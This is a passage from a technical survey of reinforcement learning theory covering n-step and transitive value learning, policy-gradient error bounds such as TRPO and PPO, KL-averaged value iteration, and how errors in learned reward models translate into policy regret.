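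Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Transitive RL*. They used the billion-transition datasets for the maze and the two puzzles and changed little besides the rule for learning values. One-step learning succeeded on 3% of attempts at the maze and on 19% and 13% at the puzzles. Regression on the number of steps that the recorded trajectories took to reach each goal, with no bootstrapping, succeeded on 79%, 47% and 37%. Regression did better even though it learns how quickly the recorded behaviour reaches a goal, not how quickly the best policy could, which suggests that bootstrapping errors substantially reduced one-step learning's success. Regression still failed on most attempts at the puzzles.

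Park and colleagues grant that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might close the gap. Their tests leave this possible on the maze, where five times more training, larger batches and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all helped the one-step method, but these changes did little on the other three tasks. They argue that a method needing impractical amounts of computation and tuning still scales badly, which is a weaker claim than that one-step learning must fail.

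Theory does not rule out learning long tasks. Park and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Ji and Du (2021), among others, in which the amount of experience needed grows very slowly with the length of the task. Those results apply to problems with a manageable number of states and a cap on the total reward, and nobody has yet turned them into a deep-learning method whose need for experience grows as slowly.

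### Choosing how far to look ahead

If bootstrapping causes errors and long targets cause bias, an intermediate n should work best, and its value should depend on the task and the data. On the humanoid maze, Abraham and colleagues found that success rose from 0% with one-step targets to 38.4% with n = 4, then fell to 6.1% with n = 64. Park and colleagues reached 91% with n = 50, but the two studies used different policies and training procedures, which may explain the difference. The amount of data also matters. On this maze, the success rate of Park and colleagues' 50-step learner was 1% with a million transitions and 82% with ten million.

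A fixed n can also help on one task and hurt on another. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) compared a one-step method with its five-step version on 30 of the more common OGBench tasks. Average success was almost the same, 49% and 48%, but the five-step version raised success from 11% to 37% on a giant maze task with a four-legged robot and lowered it from 30% to 4% on a task with two cubes.

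Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and use longer segments only to correct it. Since the best policy can do at least as well as the recorded actions, an estimate is too low if it falls below the rewards those actions earned plus the discounted estimate at the end of the segment. Their method penalises estimates that break this rule. It also penalises a later estimate if it makes following the recorded actions to that state look better than acting optimally from an earlier one. In the machine example, the bad recording has a target of 1.9, which is below the correct value of 5.26, so it does not lower that value. With segments of 64 steps, the method solved 75.7% of the maze attempts, and its estimates stayed within the possible range. When outcomes are random, the rule holds only on average, so a lucky recording can push an estimate too high. In tests with random noise added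 to the robot's actions, the method still matched or beat one-step learning.

Zheng and colleagues instead let the learner choose the length of each step. One network estimates the reward collected between two states over exactly k steps, and another proposes a value of k and a state to aim for. The learner can then join a good stretch of one recording to a good stretch of another, whereas a fixed n would also include the bad actions that followed. The method averaged 64% on the 30 tasks, compared with 59% for the best alternative. On 20 harder tasks it averaged only 12%, and the best alternatives reached 7%. Because the method aims for the best states that the data reached after k steps, it may overrate choices that were followed by lucky outcomes if outcomes are random.

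Learned simulators let a learner look further ahead without relying on recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes how a learner can generate trajectories from its current policy and use them to compute n-step targets. This avoids the bias from old actions, but prediction errors accumulate along the simulated trajectory, so such methods often simulate only a few steps. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) uses a model that takes several actions at a time, which made longer simulations more practical.

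### Joining shorter segments

*Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a blog post about the robot study, points out that n-step targets and two-level hierarchies reduce the problem only by a constant factor. With n fixed, a task twice as long still needs twice as many bootstraps. Park, Oberai and colleagues therefore build long estimates out of two shorter ones. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal and nothing is random, a goal d steps away has value γ^d, so for any intermediate state w

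V(start, goal) ≥ V(start, w) · V(w, goal)

with equality if w lies on a shortest path. A learner that keeps splitting the path in half can cover 4,096 steps in 12 levels. Taking the maximum over every possible w would favour overestimated values, so the method only considers states between the start and the goal on the same recorded trajectory. It succeeded on 79% of attempts in the maze, 97% on the 20-button puzzle and 51% on the 24-button one. This roughly matched the best n-step learner for each task, with no n to tune.

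Using fewer levels doesn't always reduce the error, because each level adds the errors of two estimates. If every fit overstates the number of steps to the goal by the same ε, the total error after T steps is (T−1)ε, whether the learner works step by step or by halves. Halving helps if short distances are easier to fit. For example, if each fit adds an error of 1% of the distance it estimates, the errors over 1,024 steps add up to about 5,200 steps when learning step by step, but only about 100 by halves. The method encourages accuracy on short segments by giving them more weight in training. So far it applies only to reaching goals, and its estimates are biased when outcomes are random.

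## Do policy-gradient methods accumulate less error?

The methods discussed so far learn values and then act greedily on them, so a small error can switch a policy from one action to another in a single update. Policy-gradient methods use a critic's values only to adjust the current policy, usually slightly. How much this reduces accumulated error depends on whether the critic makes the same mistakes in every round.

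### The performance difference lemma

The exact formula for regret in the second section compares a policy with the optimal one. Its general form compares any two policies. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π from the start. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · A^π(s_t, a_t) ]

where the new policy generates the states and actions, and the old policy's advantages score them. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002) and give this proof:

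1. The advantage A^π(s_t, a_t) is the average of r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t).
2. In the discounted sum, step t contributes +γ^(t+1)·V^π(s_{t+1}) and step t+1 contributes the same amount with a minus sign. All of these terms cancel, leaving the discounted rewards minus V^π(s_0).
3. The rewards come from running the new policy, so they average J(π′). The remaining term averages −J(π).

On the three-state machine with γ = 0.9, let the old policy be "always run" and the new one "repair when worn". Under the old policy, running a good machine has an advantage of 0 and repairing a worn one has an advantage of 0.71. The new policy repairs at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the gain is 0.71 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 3.36. This equals the regret of "always run" calculated in the first section by comparing values.

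Now suppose a critic supplies estimates Â in place of A^π. The true gain equals the predicted gain minus the discounted sum of Â − A^π along the new policy's path. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the predicted gain is too high by at most ε/(1−γ). Only errors in the state-action pairs that the new policy visits affect this gap, but the critic's data usually come from the old policy. Choosing the new policy for its high Â also tends to favor actions that the critic overestimates.

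### When a wrong critic gives the right gradient

The policy gradient theorem follows from the lemma. Change the policy's parameters slightly, and the gain is the sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of the old advantages averaged over the new action probabilities. With the old probabilities, this average is zero in every state. A small change in how often each state occurs therefore multiplies something that is close to zero, and to first order only the change in action probabilities matters. This gives the gradient formula from the first section, 1/(1−γ) times the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A^π(s, a) over the old policy's own visits, which the learner can estimate from data it already has. With a critic in place of the true advantages, the gradient is off by

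1/(1−γ) · E[∇ log π(a|s) · (Â(s, a) − A^π(s, a))]

A critic error that is the same for every action in a state does not change the expected policy gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's actions. On a worn machine, overrating both actions by 100 therefore has no effect, but overrating only running by 1 turns repair's true lead of 0.71 into a deficit of 0.29, and the update makes the policy choose repair less often.

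There is a condition under which the bias vanishes even though the critic is wrong. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Sutton and others. The critic must be a weighted sum of the components of ∇ log π, Â = w · ∇ log π(a|s), with weights that minimise the average squared error on the policy's own states and actions. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so

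E[∇ log π(a|s) · (A^π(s, a) − Â(s, a))] = 0

which means that the gradient's bias is zero. Suppose two equally common states share one policy parameter, and the policy picks each of two actions half the time. The first action is better by 3 in one state and worse by 1 in the other. A compatible critic has to report the same lead in both states, and the best fit is 1. It is wrong by 2 in each state, but the gradient is exact, because the parameter can only make the first action more likely in both states together, and on average that action leads by 1.

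The guarantee requires unbiased targets and a completed fit. Most practical critics are separate neural networks with bootstrapped targets, which meet neither requirement.

### How far to trust the critic

Generalised advantage estimation sets how much the advantage estimate relies on observed rewards and how much on the critic. It starts from the one-step error of a value estimate V̂,

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

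and adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ works as in TD(λ). At λ = 1 the critic's later values cancel, as in the proof of the lemma, and only −V̂(s_t) remains. This term is the same for every action, so the gradient is unbiased however bad the critic is. For λ between 0 and 1, the critic's error k steps ahead enters the expected estimate with weight γ(1−λ)(γλ)^(k−1). The table gives these weights for γ = 0.99, along with the noise in the estimate if the one-step errors are independent and equally noisy.

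| λ | Weight on an error in the next state only | Weight on an error in every later state | Noise, relative to λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |

With λ = 0.95, an error confined to the next state almost disappears, but the noise roughly triples. An error that persists along the whole path barely shrinks. It biases the gradient only if different actions lead to paths with different errors, for example if the critic overestimates the value of everything that follows one particular action. Reducing this bias requires a higher λ or a better critic, since more data reduces only the noise.

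### Why small steps help

A real update has some size, so the gradient's first-order argument is not enough. Schulman and colleagues use a surrogate objective L, which keeps the old policy's states and changes only the action probabilities:

L(π′) = J(π) + E[ Σ γ^t · Ā(s_t) ]

Here the old policy generates the states, and Ā(s) is the average of A^π(s, a) over the new policy's actions. Kakade and Langford bounded the gap between L and the true value for a method they called conservative policy iteration. It finds an approximately greedy policy in each round, but follows it only with probability α and otherwise follows the old policy. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any new policy:

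J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα²/(1−γ)²

In this penalty, ε is the largest size of the old policy's advantage for any state and action, γ is the discount factor, and α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. It is also the smallest probability with which the two policies pick different actions if they share their random numbers as well as possible. The proof uses this second meaning:

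1. The old policy's advantages average zero in each state, and the new policy differs from it with probability at most α. So Ā(s) is at most 2αε in size.
2. Before step t, the policies have disagreed at least once with probability at most 1 − (1−α)^t. Without a disagreement they are in the same state. With one, the two values of Ā can differ by up to 4αε.
3. Summing 4αε · (1 − (1−α)^t) with weights γ^t gives 4εγα²/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))), which is at most the penalty above.

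The surrogate accounts correctly for the first disagreement, so its error comes only from cases with two or more. The probability of these cases is of order α², so halving the step reduces the penalty to a quarter and the predicted gain to a half.

The guarantee allows only tiny steps when the horizon is long. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a change of α = 0.01 can raise the surrogate by at most 2, while the penalty is 3.96. The guaranteed gain is largest at about α = 0.0025, a change in one action out of 400, where it is at most 0.25. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence between successive policies, which permits larger steps but is not covered by the proof. Their method, TRPO, learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation and to play Atari games, and it tended to improve steadily with little tuning. TRPO also checks that each step raises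 the surrogate, because large steps occasionally ruined the policy without this check.

Current work on language models, including *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), starts from the same bound. Both papers use a sharper inequality between the two distances, α² ≤ KL/2 instead of α² ≤ KL, which would halve the penalty when it is written in terms of KL divergence. The widely used method PPO clips the objective instead of explicitly limiting the policy change, so an action brings no further gain once its probability has changed by a set fraction. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that clipping does not define a formal trust region, because an update can move the policy arbitrarily far past the clipping point. The paper adds that a different theoretical framework does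 guarantee improvement for the clipped objective.

All of these bounds assume exact advantages. If the critic's advantages can be off by b, the predicted gain can be too high by 2αb/(1−γ). This error scales with α because only the changed action choices matter. In the example above, with α = 0.0025 and b = 0.5, the error can reach 0.25, enough to cancel the guaranteed gain. Smaller steps limit the harm a bad critic can do in one round, but they reduce the gain in the same proportion. If the critic ranks the actions wrongly, no step size turns the update into an improvement.

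### Coverage of one policy instead of all

Small steps also relax the coverage condition. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, compared conservative policy iteration with ordinary policy iteration and with two methods that run several policies in sequence. His ε is the average amount by which a round's new policy falls short of the exact greedy policy. The table omits constants.

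| Method | Policies the data must cover | Regret, apart from coverage | Rounds | Policies stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate policy iteration | All | ε/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | Optimal | ε/(1−γ)² | 1/ε² | One per round |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | Optimal | ε · log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | One per round |
| Cycling through the last m policies | Optimal, plus a term for all that shrinks as γ^m | ε · log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | m |

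With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, most of the methods need about 700 rounds (third column of requirements), while conservative policy iteration needs a million.

Policy search by dynamic programming gets most of both advantages. Bagnell and others proposed it in 2003 for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and Scherrer adapted it to endless ones. Each round adds a policy to the front of a plan, which runs from newest to oldest like the cycles in the second section. Let g_k(s) be the regret of the plan after k rounds and e_k(s) the shortfall of the newest policy's first action. Taking the optimal action first and then following the old plan beats the new plan by at most e_k(s), so

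g_k(s) ≤ e_k(s) + γ · E[g_{k−1}(s′)]

where s′ is the state that the optimal action leads to. Unrolling this inequality follows the optimal policy's path and no other, so the data need to cover only that path. In ordinary policy iteration, the newest policy keeps acting after its first mistake, and the bound must also cover whatever states it then reaches. If the data cover the optimal policy at every separate step, a stricter condition, Scherrer's second bound for the sequential method has only one factor of 1/(1−γ).

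Scherrer tested the methods on about 800 small random MDPs in which he could compute regret exactly. Conservative policy iteration with its original step sizes took several million rounds on one problem with 100 states, so he used two variants instead, one with a fixed step size α of 0.1 and one that searched for a good step size. Both did clearly better than ordinary policy iteration, which was the worst on average and varied most. Policy search by dynamic programming matched their average and varied least. The differences nearly vanished when each action could lead to many states, which spreads every policy's visits over more of the state space and makes coverage easier. Scherrer cautions that he compares the methods at the same ε, although finding a nearly greedy policy may be harder for some methods than for others.

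### Three sources of regret

Storing a policy for every round is impractical for large networks. The natural policy gradient keeps a single set of weights and still changes the policy gradually. It rescales the gradient so that the size of a step is measured by how much the action probabilities change. The direction of the step is the weight vector w of the compatible critic. With a separate parameter for each state and action, a step of size η multiplies each action's probability by exp(η · A(s, a)/(1−γ)) and normalizes the probabilities to sum to one.

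When the advantages are exact, Agarwal and colleagues prove that this version comes within ε of the optimal value after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) rounds, whatever the number of states or actions. At γ = 0.99 that is 20,000 rounds to come within 1 of the optimum. With fitted advantages and T rounds, they bound the expected regret of the best policy found along the way, measured against any comparison policy:

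regret ≤ c · √(log|A|/T)/(1−γ) + √(κ · ε_stat/(1−γ)³) + √ε_bias/(1−γ)

The first term is the optimisation error. |A| is the number of actions, and c depends on the size of the updates and how smoothly the policy responds to them. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this term.

The second term is statistical. ε_stat is the extra squared error of the fitted critic over the best possible fit, measured on the learner's own data. κ measures how much that error can grow on the states the comparison policy visits. For a variant with d fixed features, there is a starting distribution that keeps κ at or below d, even with infinitely many states. With the paper's simple sampling scheme, halving the term takes sixteen times as much data.

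The third term comes from distribution shift. ε_bias is the squared error that the best fit to the learner's data makes on the comparison policy's states and actions. More rounds or samples do not remove it, though a richer policy class may. For γ = 0.99, κ = 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in both terms, the statistical term is 32 and the distribution-shift term is 1, when the largest possible value is 100. Statistical error therefore adds more to this bound than distribution shift does, but a developer can reduce statistical error by collecting more data.

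Squaring the errors in these terms removes their signs. In an earlier step of the proof, the critic contributes 1/(1−γ) times its signed error along the comparison policy's path, averaged over rounds. An overestimate in one round can therefore offset an underestimate in another.

### Averaging errors with a KL penalty

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, found the same effect in approximate value iteration with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. (The penalty in the first section is for moving away from a fixed reference policy.) If τ is the price of moving, the best new policy in each round is

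π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s, a)/τ)

If the policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions, repeated multiplication gives π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ exp((Q_0 + … + Q_k)/τ). This policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, whereas a greedy policy depends only on the last one. The regret then depends on the average error.

1. Let M_k = τ · log Σ_a exp((Q_0 + … + Q_k)/τ), a smoothed maximum of the summed estimates. The penalised value that enters the next Bellman target equals M_k − M_{k−1}.
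2. When one adds up the targets of K rounds, every M cancels except the first and the last. Dividing by K shows that the average estimate equals its own Bellman update plus the average error ε̄, up to terms that shrink as 1/K.
3. The average estimate therefore has a Bellman residual of about ε̄, and the policy is nearly greedy for it. The second section's argument from the residual then gives

regret ≤ 2‖ε̄‖∞/(1−γ) + a term of order 1/((1−γ)²K)

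This bound has one factor of the horizon instead of the classical bound's two. At γ = 0.99 with errors of 0.01, the first term is at most 2 even if all errors have the same sign, compared with 198 for ordinary value iteration. On the chain that makes the classical bound exact, the first term tends to zero because the +ε error at a state in one round cancels the −ε error at the same state in the next.

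Suppose a state has two actions, A and B, that lead to the same next state, and A's true value is 0.2 higher than B's. In each round, the estimate of this difference contains a new random error. The table uses τ = 1 and starts from equal probabilities. In the last column, each estimate also has a constant error of −0.5.

| Round | Random error | Estimated lead of A | Greedy choice | Chance of A with the KL penalty | Same, with a constant error of −0.5 |
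| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.7 | A | 67% | 55% |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | B | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | +0.7 | +0.9 | A | 71% | 35% |
| 4 | +0.4 | +0.6 | A | 82% | 38% |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | B | 75% | 20% |
| 6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | B | 73% | 12% |
| 7 | +0.8 | +1.0 | A | 88% | 18% |
| 8 | −0.7 | −0.5 | B | 82% | 8% |
| 9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | A | 91% | 10% |
| 10 | −0.4 | −0.2 | B | 89% | 5% |

The random errors average 0.01 over the ten rounds. The greedy policy picks the wrong action in five rounds, including the last, while the penalised policy ends up choosing A 89% of the time. With the constant error, the average lead is −0.29 and the penalised policy settles on B. The greedy policy would still pick A in the same five rounds, so in this example averaging makes a biased learner choose the wrong action more consistently.

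The average of K independent errors typically shrinks as 1/√K. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) of the work notes that the penalised method converges when errors are independent and average zero, a guarantee that standard approximate dynamic programming lacks. However, the penalised method makes slow progress at the start. At γ = 0.99, the second term of the bound needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to fall to 1, whereas the effect of the starting point in ordinary value iteration becomes negligible within about a thousand. The cancellation in step 2 also requires the exact penalised policy in every round, and a network that only approximates this policy adds further errors.

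### Which errors remain

Policy-gradient methods with small steps avoid some of the worst cases in the earlier sections. A critic that evaluates the current policy takes no maximum over actions, so it avoids the upward bias that the maximum creates. If it also learns from that policy's own data with fixed features, the convergence theorem for on-policy TD learning applies. Gradual updates can work with coverage of only one good policy, and averaging can remove one factor of the horizon from the error bound.

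But successive critics are rarely independent, because developers usually start each fit from the previous weights and successive policies visit similar states. If the critic's network cannot represent some distinction between states, it will get that distinction wrong in every round. A bootstrapped critic can also accumulate error over the horizon before the policy update uses it.

Gradual updates do not remove the need for exploration either. Agarwal and colleagues show that plain gradient methods depend on coverage of the optimal policy even when every gradient is exact. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. If a policy picks the right one of two actions half the time in each of 50 states, and any mistake ends the attempt, it reaches the reward about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The gradient is about equally small, so its size barely distinguishes an untrained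 policy from a fully trained one.

An error in a fixed reward function is the extreme case of a systematic error. It is the same in every round, so neither averaging nor taking smaller steps reduces it.

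## What does an error in a learned reward do to the policy?

The bounds so far measure a policy's performance under the same reward that the learner optimised. When the reward is learned, the developer wants the policy to do well under r, but the learner optimises the learned reward r̂. With perfect planning, the learner finds the best policy for r̂, and that policy's regret under r depends on where r and r̂ differ.

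### An error of at most δ everywhere

Suppose r̂(s, a) lies within δ of r(s, a) for every state and action. Changing the reward does not change where a fixed policy π goes, so its values under the two rewards differ only by the errors along its path:

value under r̂ − value under r = E[ Σ γ^t · (r̂(s_t, a_t) − r(s_t, a_t)) ]

Each term is at most γ^t · δ, so the difference is at most δ/(1−γ). Let π* be the optimal policy for r and π̂ the optimal policy for r̂.

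1. π* is worth at most δ/(1−γ) more under r than under r̂.
2. Under r̂, π̂ is worth at least as much as π*.
3. π̂ is worth at most δ/(1−γ) more under r̂ than under r.

Together these give

regret ≤ 2δ/(1−γ)

A single state with two actions reaches this bound. If the actions' true rewards are 2δ and 0 and the learned reward gives both δ, a policy that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2δ at every step. The loss is often smaller. In the first section's example, where the learned reward for a broken machine is 0.5 per step, the bound is 10 and the true regret is 3.36. An error below about 0.41 would have caused no regret, because repairing a worn machine would still have looked better.

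Singh and Yee extended their theorem on greedy policies to cover wrong rewards as well as wrong values. The greedy action now only has to look best under r̂ and V̂ together. Putting r in place of r̂ can cost δ on each side of the comparison, just as putting V* in place of V̂ can cost γε. The largest regret L therefore satisfies L ≤ 2γε + 2δ + γL, which gives

regret ≤ (2γε + 2δ)/(1−γ)

Here ε is the distance from V̂ to the optimal values for the true reward. A learner that plans with r̂ finds the optimal values for r̂, which may be δ/(1−γ) away from those for the true reward. Substituting that for ε gives a bound of 2δ/(1−γ)², which is larger than the bound from the direct proof by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). The corollary is loose because it covers any V̂ within ε of the optimal values, whereas the learner's values are exactly optimal for r̂.

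It is better to bound the regret under r̂ first and then add 2δ/(1−γ) for the switch to r. For approximate value iteration with an error of up to ε in each round, this gives

regret ≤ 2δ/(1−γ) + 2γε/(1−γ)²

At γ = 0.99, with both errors at 0.01, the reward error contributes 2 to the bound and the value errors contribute 198. So fresh value errors in every round have a larger worst-case effect than a reward error of the same size. But better fitting can reduce the value errors, and cutting ε to 0.0001 lowers their contribution to 1.98. The reward error still contributes 2 even when planning is exact.

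### A small average error

Training a reward model controls its average error on the data, but this only weakly limits its largest error. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, and γ = 0.99. The good action has a true reward of 0.9, and the learned reward r̂ is correct for it. The bad action has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1, and it makes up 0.1% of the data. The average error is therefore 0.001. If the error were that small for both actions, the regret would be at most 0.2. But the optimal policy for r̂ takes the bad action at every step and loses 0.9 each time, for a discounted total of 90, which is the entire return of the good action. The policy's coverage coefficient is 1,000, which equals the ratio of the error on the action it takes (1) to the average error on the data (0.001).

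Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied which training data prevent a reward model with low average error from producing a policy with high regret. They call a data distribution safe for an error ε and a regret L if every policy that is optimal under a reward model with average error at most ε has regret below L. They express the error as a fraction of the range of rewards, and the regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

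If the data include every state and action with some positive probability, a small enough ε makes them safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1−γ)/√2 · (range of policy values / range of rewards) · (share of the rarest state-action pair) · L

and this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. In the two-action example it requires an error below 0.0007 · L, while the actual error, as a fraction of the range, was 0.0011. With a million state-action pairs, the rarest makes up at most a millionth of the data, so the error must be below 0.0000007.

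For any fixed ε, though, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose a policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can agree with r everywhere else but give those pairs the highest possible reward. Its average error is below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal under it, because that policy collects the highest reward at every step. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no state-action pairs in common, any dataset must cover at least one of them this thinly, so no data distribution is safe. For an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of those styles will be very rare in the training data.

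The same conclusion holds, with different numbers, when the policy is penalised for moving away from a reference policy. If the data cover everything and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised objective, a small enough error guarantees that the new policy has lower regret than the reference policy. But for a fixed error, the data are again unsafe if their coverage of the worst policy falls below a threshold that depends on the strength of the penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove a matching result for reward models trained on comparisons and optimised with a KL penalty. In that setting, the data are unsafe if, for each prompt, the reference policy gives a very low probability to a bad response.

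The exact solution from the first section shows why the penalty can fail when a bad response is rare. Suppose the two actions are responses, the reference policy gives the bad one 0.1% of the time, and β = 0.1. If the learned reward for the bad response is 1, the optimised policy gives it only 0.27% of the time, so the penalty works. A learned reward of 2.05 would raise this to 99%, with an average error of just 0.002. If the reference policy gave the bad response once in a million times, reaching 99% would take a learned reward of 2.74, but the average error would be under 0.000003. As the bad response becomes rarer, the overestimate needed grows only logarithmically, while its weight in the average error shrinks proportionally.

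This analysis is worst-case, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model. Lukas Fluri notes in a summary of the paper that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause. In the two-action example, a dataset of 100,000 labels would contain about a hundred for the bad action, and most models would learn from them that the action is worth 0. The danger is greater when a behaviour is so rare that the data contain no examples of it.

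### Large errors that change nothing

Adding 5 to every reward is an error of 5 everywhere. At γ = 0.99, the uniform bound allows a regret of 1,000 for it, but every policy simply gains 500 and the best one stays the best. (This is true of tasks that never end. If an episode can end early, a bonus per step favours policies that put off the end.)

Potential-based shaping is a more general change of this kind. For any function Φ of the state, set

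r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum, each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, and only −Φ(s_0) remains. The values of all policies that start in the same state therefore change by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. On the three-state machine with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 10 for a good machine and 0 otherwise. Running a good machine now earns −9 instead of 1, and repairing a worn one earns 9 instead of 0. The optimal policy's value from a good machine falls from 5.26 to −4.74, but the policy is still optimal.

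A small error can also reverse the ranking of policies. If all rewards lie between −0.001 and 0.001, reversing every sign changes each reward by at most 0.002, but the best policy under the reversed rewards is the worst under the true ones. The loss is small in absolute terms, but it equals the whole difference in return between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore standardises two reward functions before comparing them. One version replaces each reward with the advantage it implies under a fixed policy, such as random choice, which removes any shaping, and then divides by the overall size. The distance between the standardised rewards is zero exactly when the two original rewards rank all policies alike. Up to constant factors, this distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, with regret measured as a fraction of the difference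 in return between the best and worst policies.

On 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random MDPs, this distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). Estimates from samples can be rough. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the reversed reward. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to test a reward-learning method on problems where that reward is known, but not to certify a reward model for human preferences.

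A developer could instead train a policy on the learned reward and look at how the policy behaves, but a bad reward model can pass this test. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. They pointed out that many earlier studies had checked only the policy trained alongside the reward.

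Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories, by judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, leave only two things about the reward undetermined. One is shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, which is harmless. The other is the reward for transitions that never happen, which matters only if the environment changes. For example, if running a worn machine always breaks it, comparisons can't show what the reward should be when it survives. If someone then fits a stronger part, the reward model's score for survival is a guess. Judges who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show which trajectory is better but not by how much, and planning requires both when outcomes are random.

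### When the best fit picks the wrong action

With limited comparisons, the scores that best fit the data can lead to poor choices of action. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, using four actions whose rewards depend on two unknown weights, u = −1 and w = 0.1. Action 1 is worth u + w, action 2 is worth u, action 3 is worth 0 and action 4 is worth w. All but one of the n comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, so they determine w very accurately but contain no information about u. In the remaining comparison, between actions 2 and 3, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the judge a 27% chance of preferring action 2, which is worse. If that happens, the best fit makes u as large as the model allows.

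The table shows the scores in that case for large n, with the size limit that Zhu and colleagues place on the weights.

| Action | True reward | Best-fitting score | Lowest plausible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A policy that maximizes the best-fit scores takes action 1 and loses 1.0. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, because the extra comparisons are all of the pair that is already well estimated. A pessimistic learner chooses actions by their lowest plausible scores, so it avoids actions 1 and 2, whose scores depend on u, and its loss shrinks as 1/√n.

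In general, the pessimistic learner's loss is of order √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons, multiplied by a coverage coefficient for the best action alone. Because comparisons only provide information about differences, this coefficient measures how well the data cover the difference between the best action and a reference point, such as a typical response. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of them. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues obtain an error term that does not vanish with more data. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the original model as a practical substitute for pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

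### Rewards that correlate with the true one

A developer often has no bound on the error of a learned reward, but can expect the learned reward to rise and fall with the true reward in ordinary situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a guarantee on this, assuming that r̂ and r have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. One of the paper's examples is a traffic controller for a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so that the motorway flows freely and the cars on the ramps never arrive.

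A short derivation gives their guarantee.

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The learned reward is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1−ρ²) times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Under a new policy, the average remainder can rise to at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Here χ² is the average, over the new policy's visits, of how many times more often it visits a state-action pair than the reference policy does, minus 1.
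3. Solving for the true reward gives

true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1−ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

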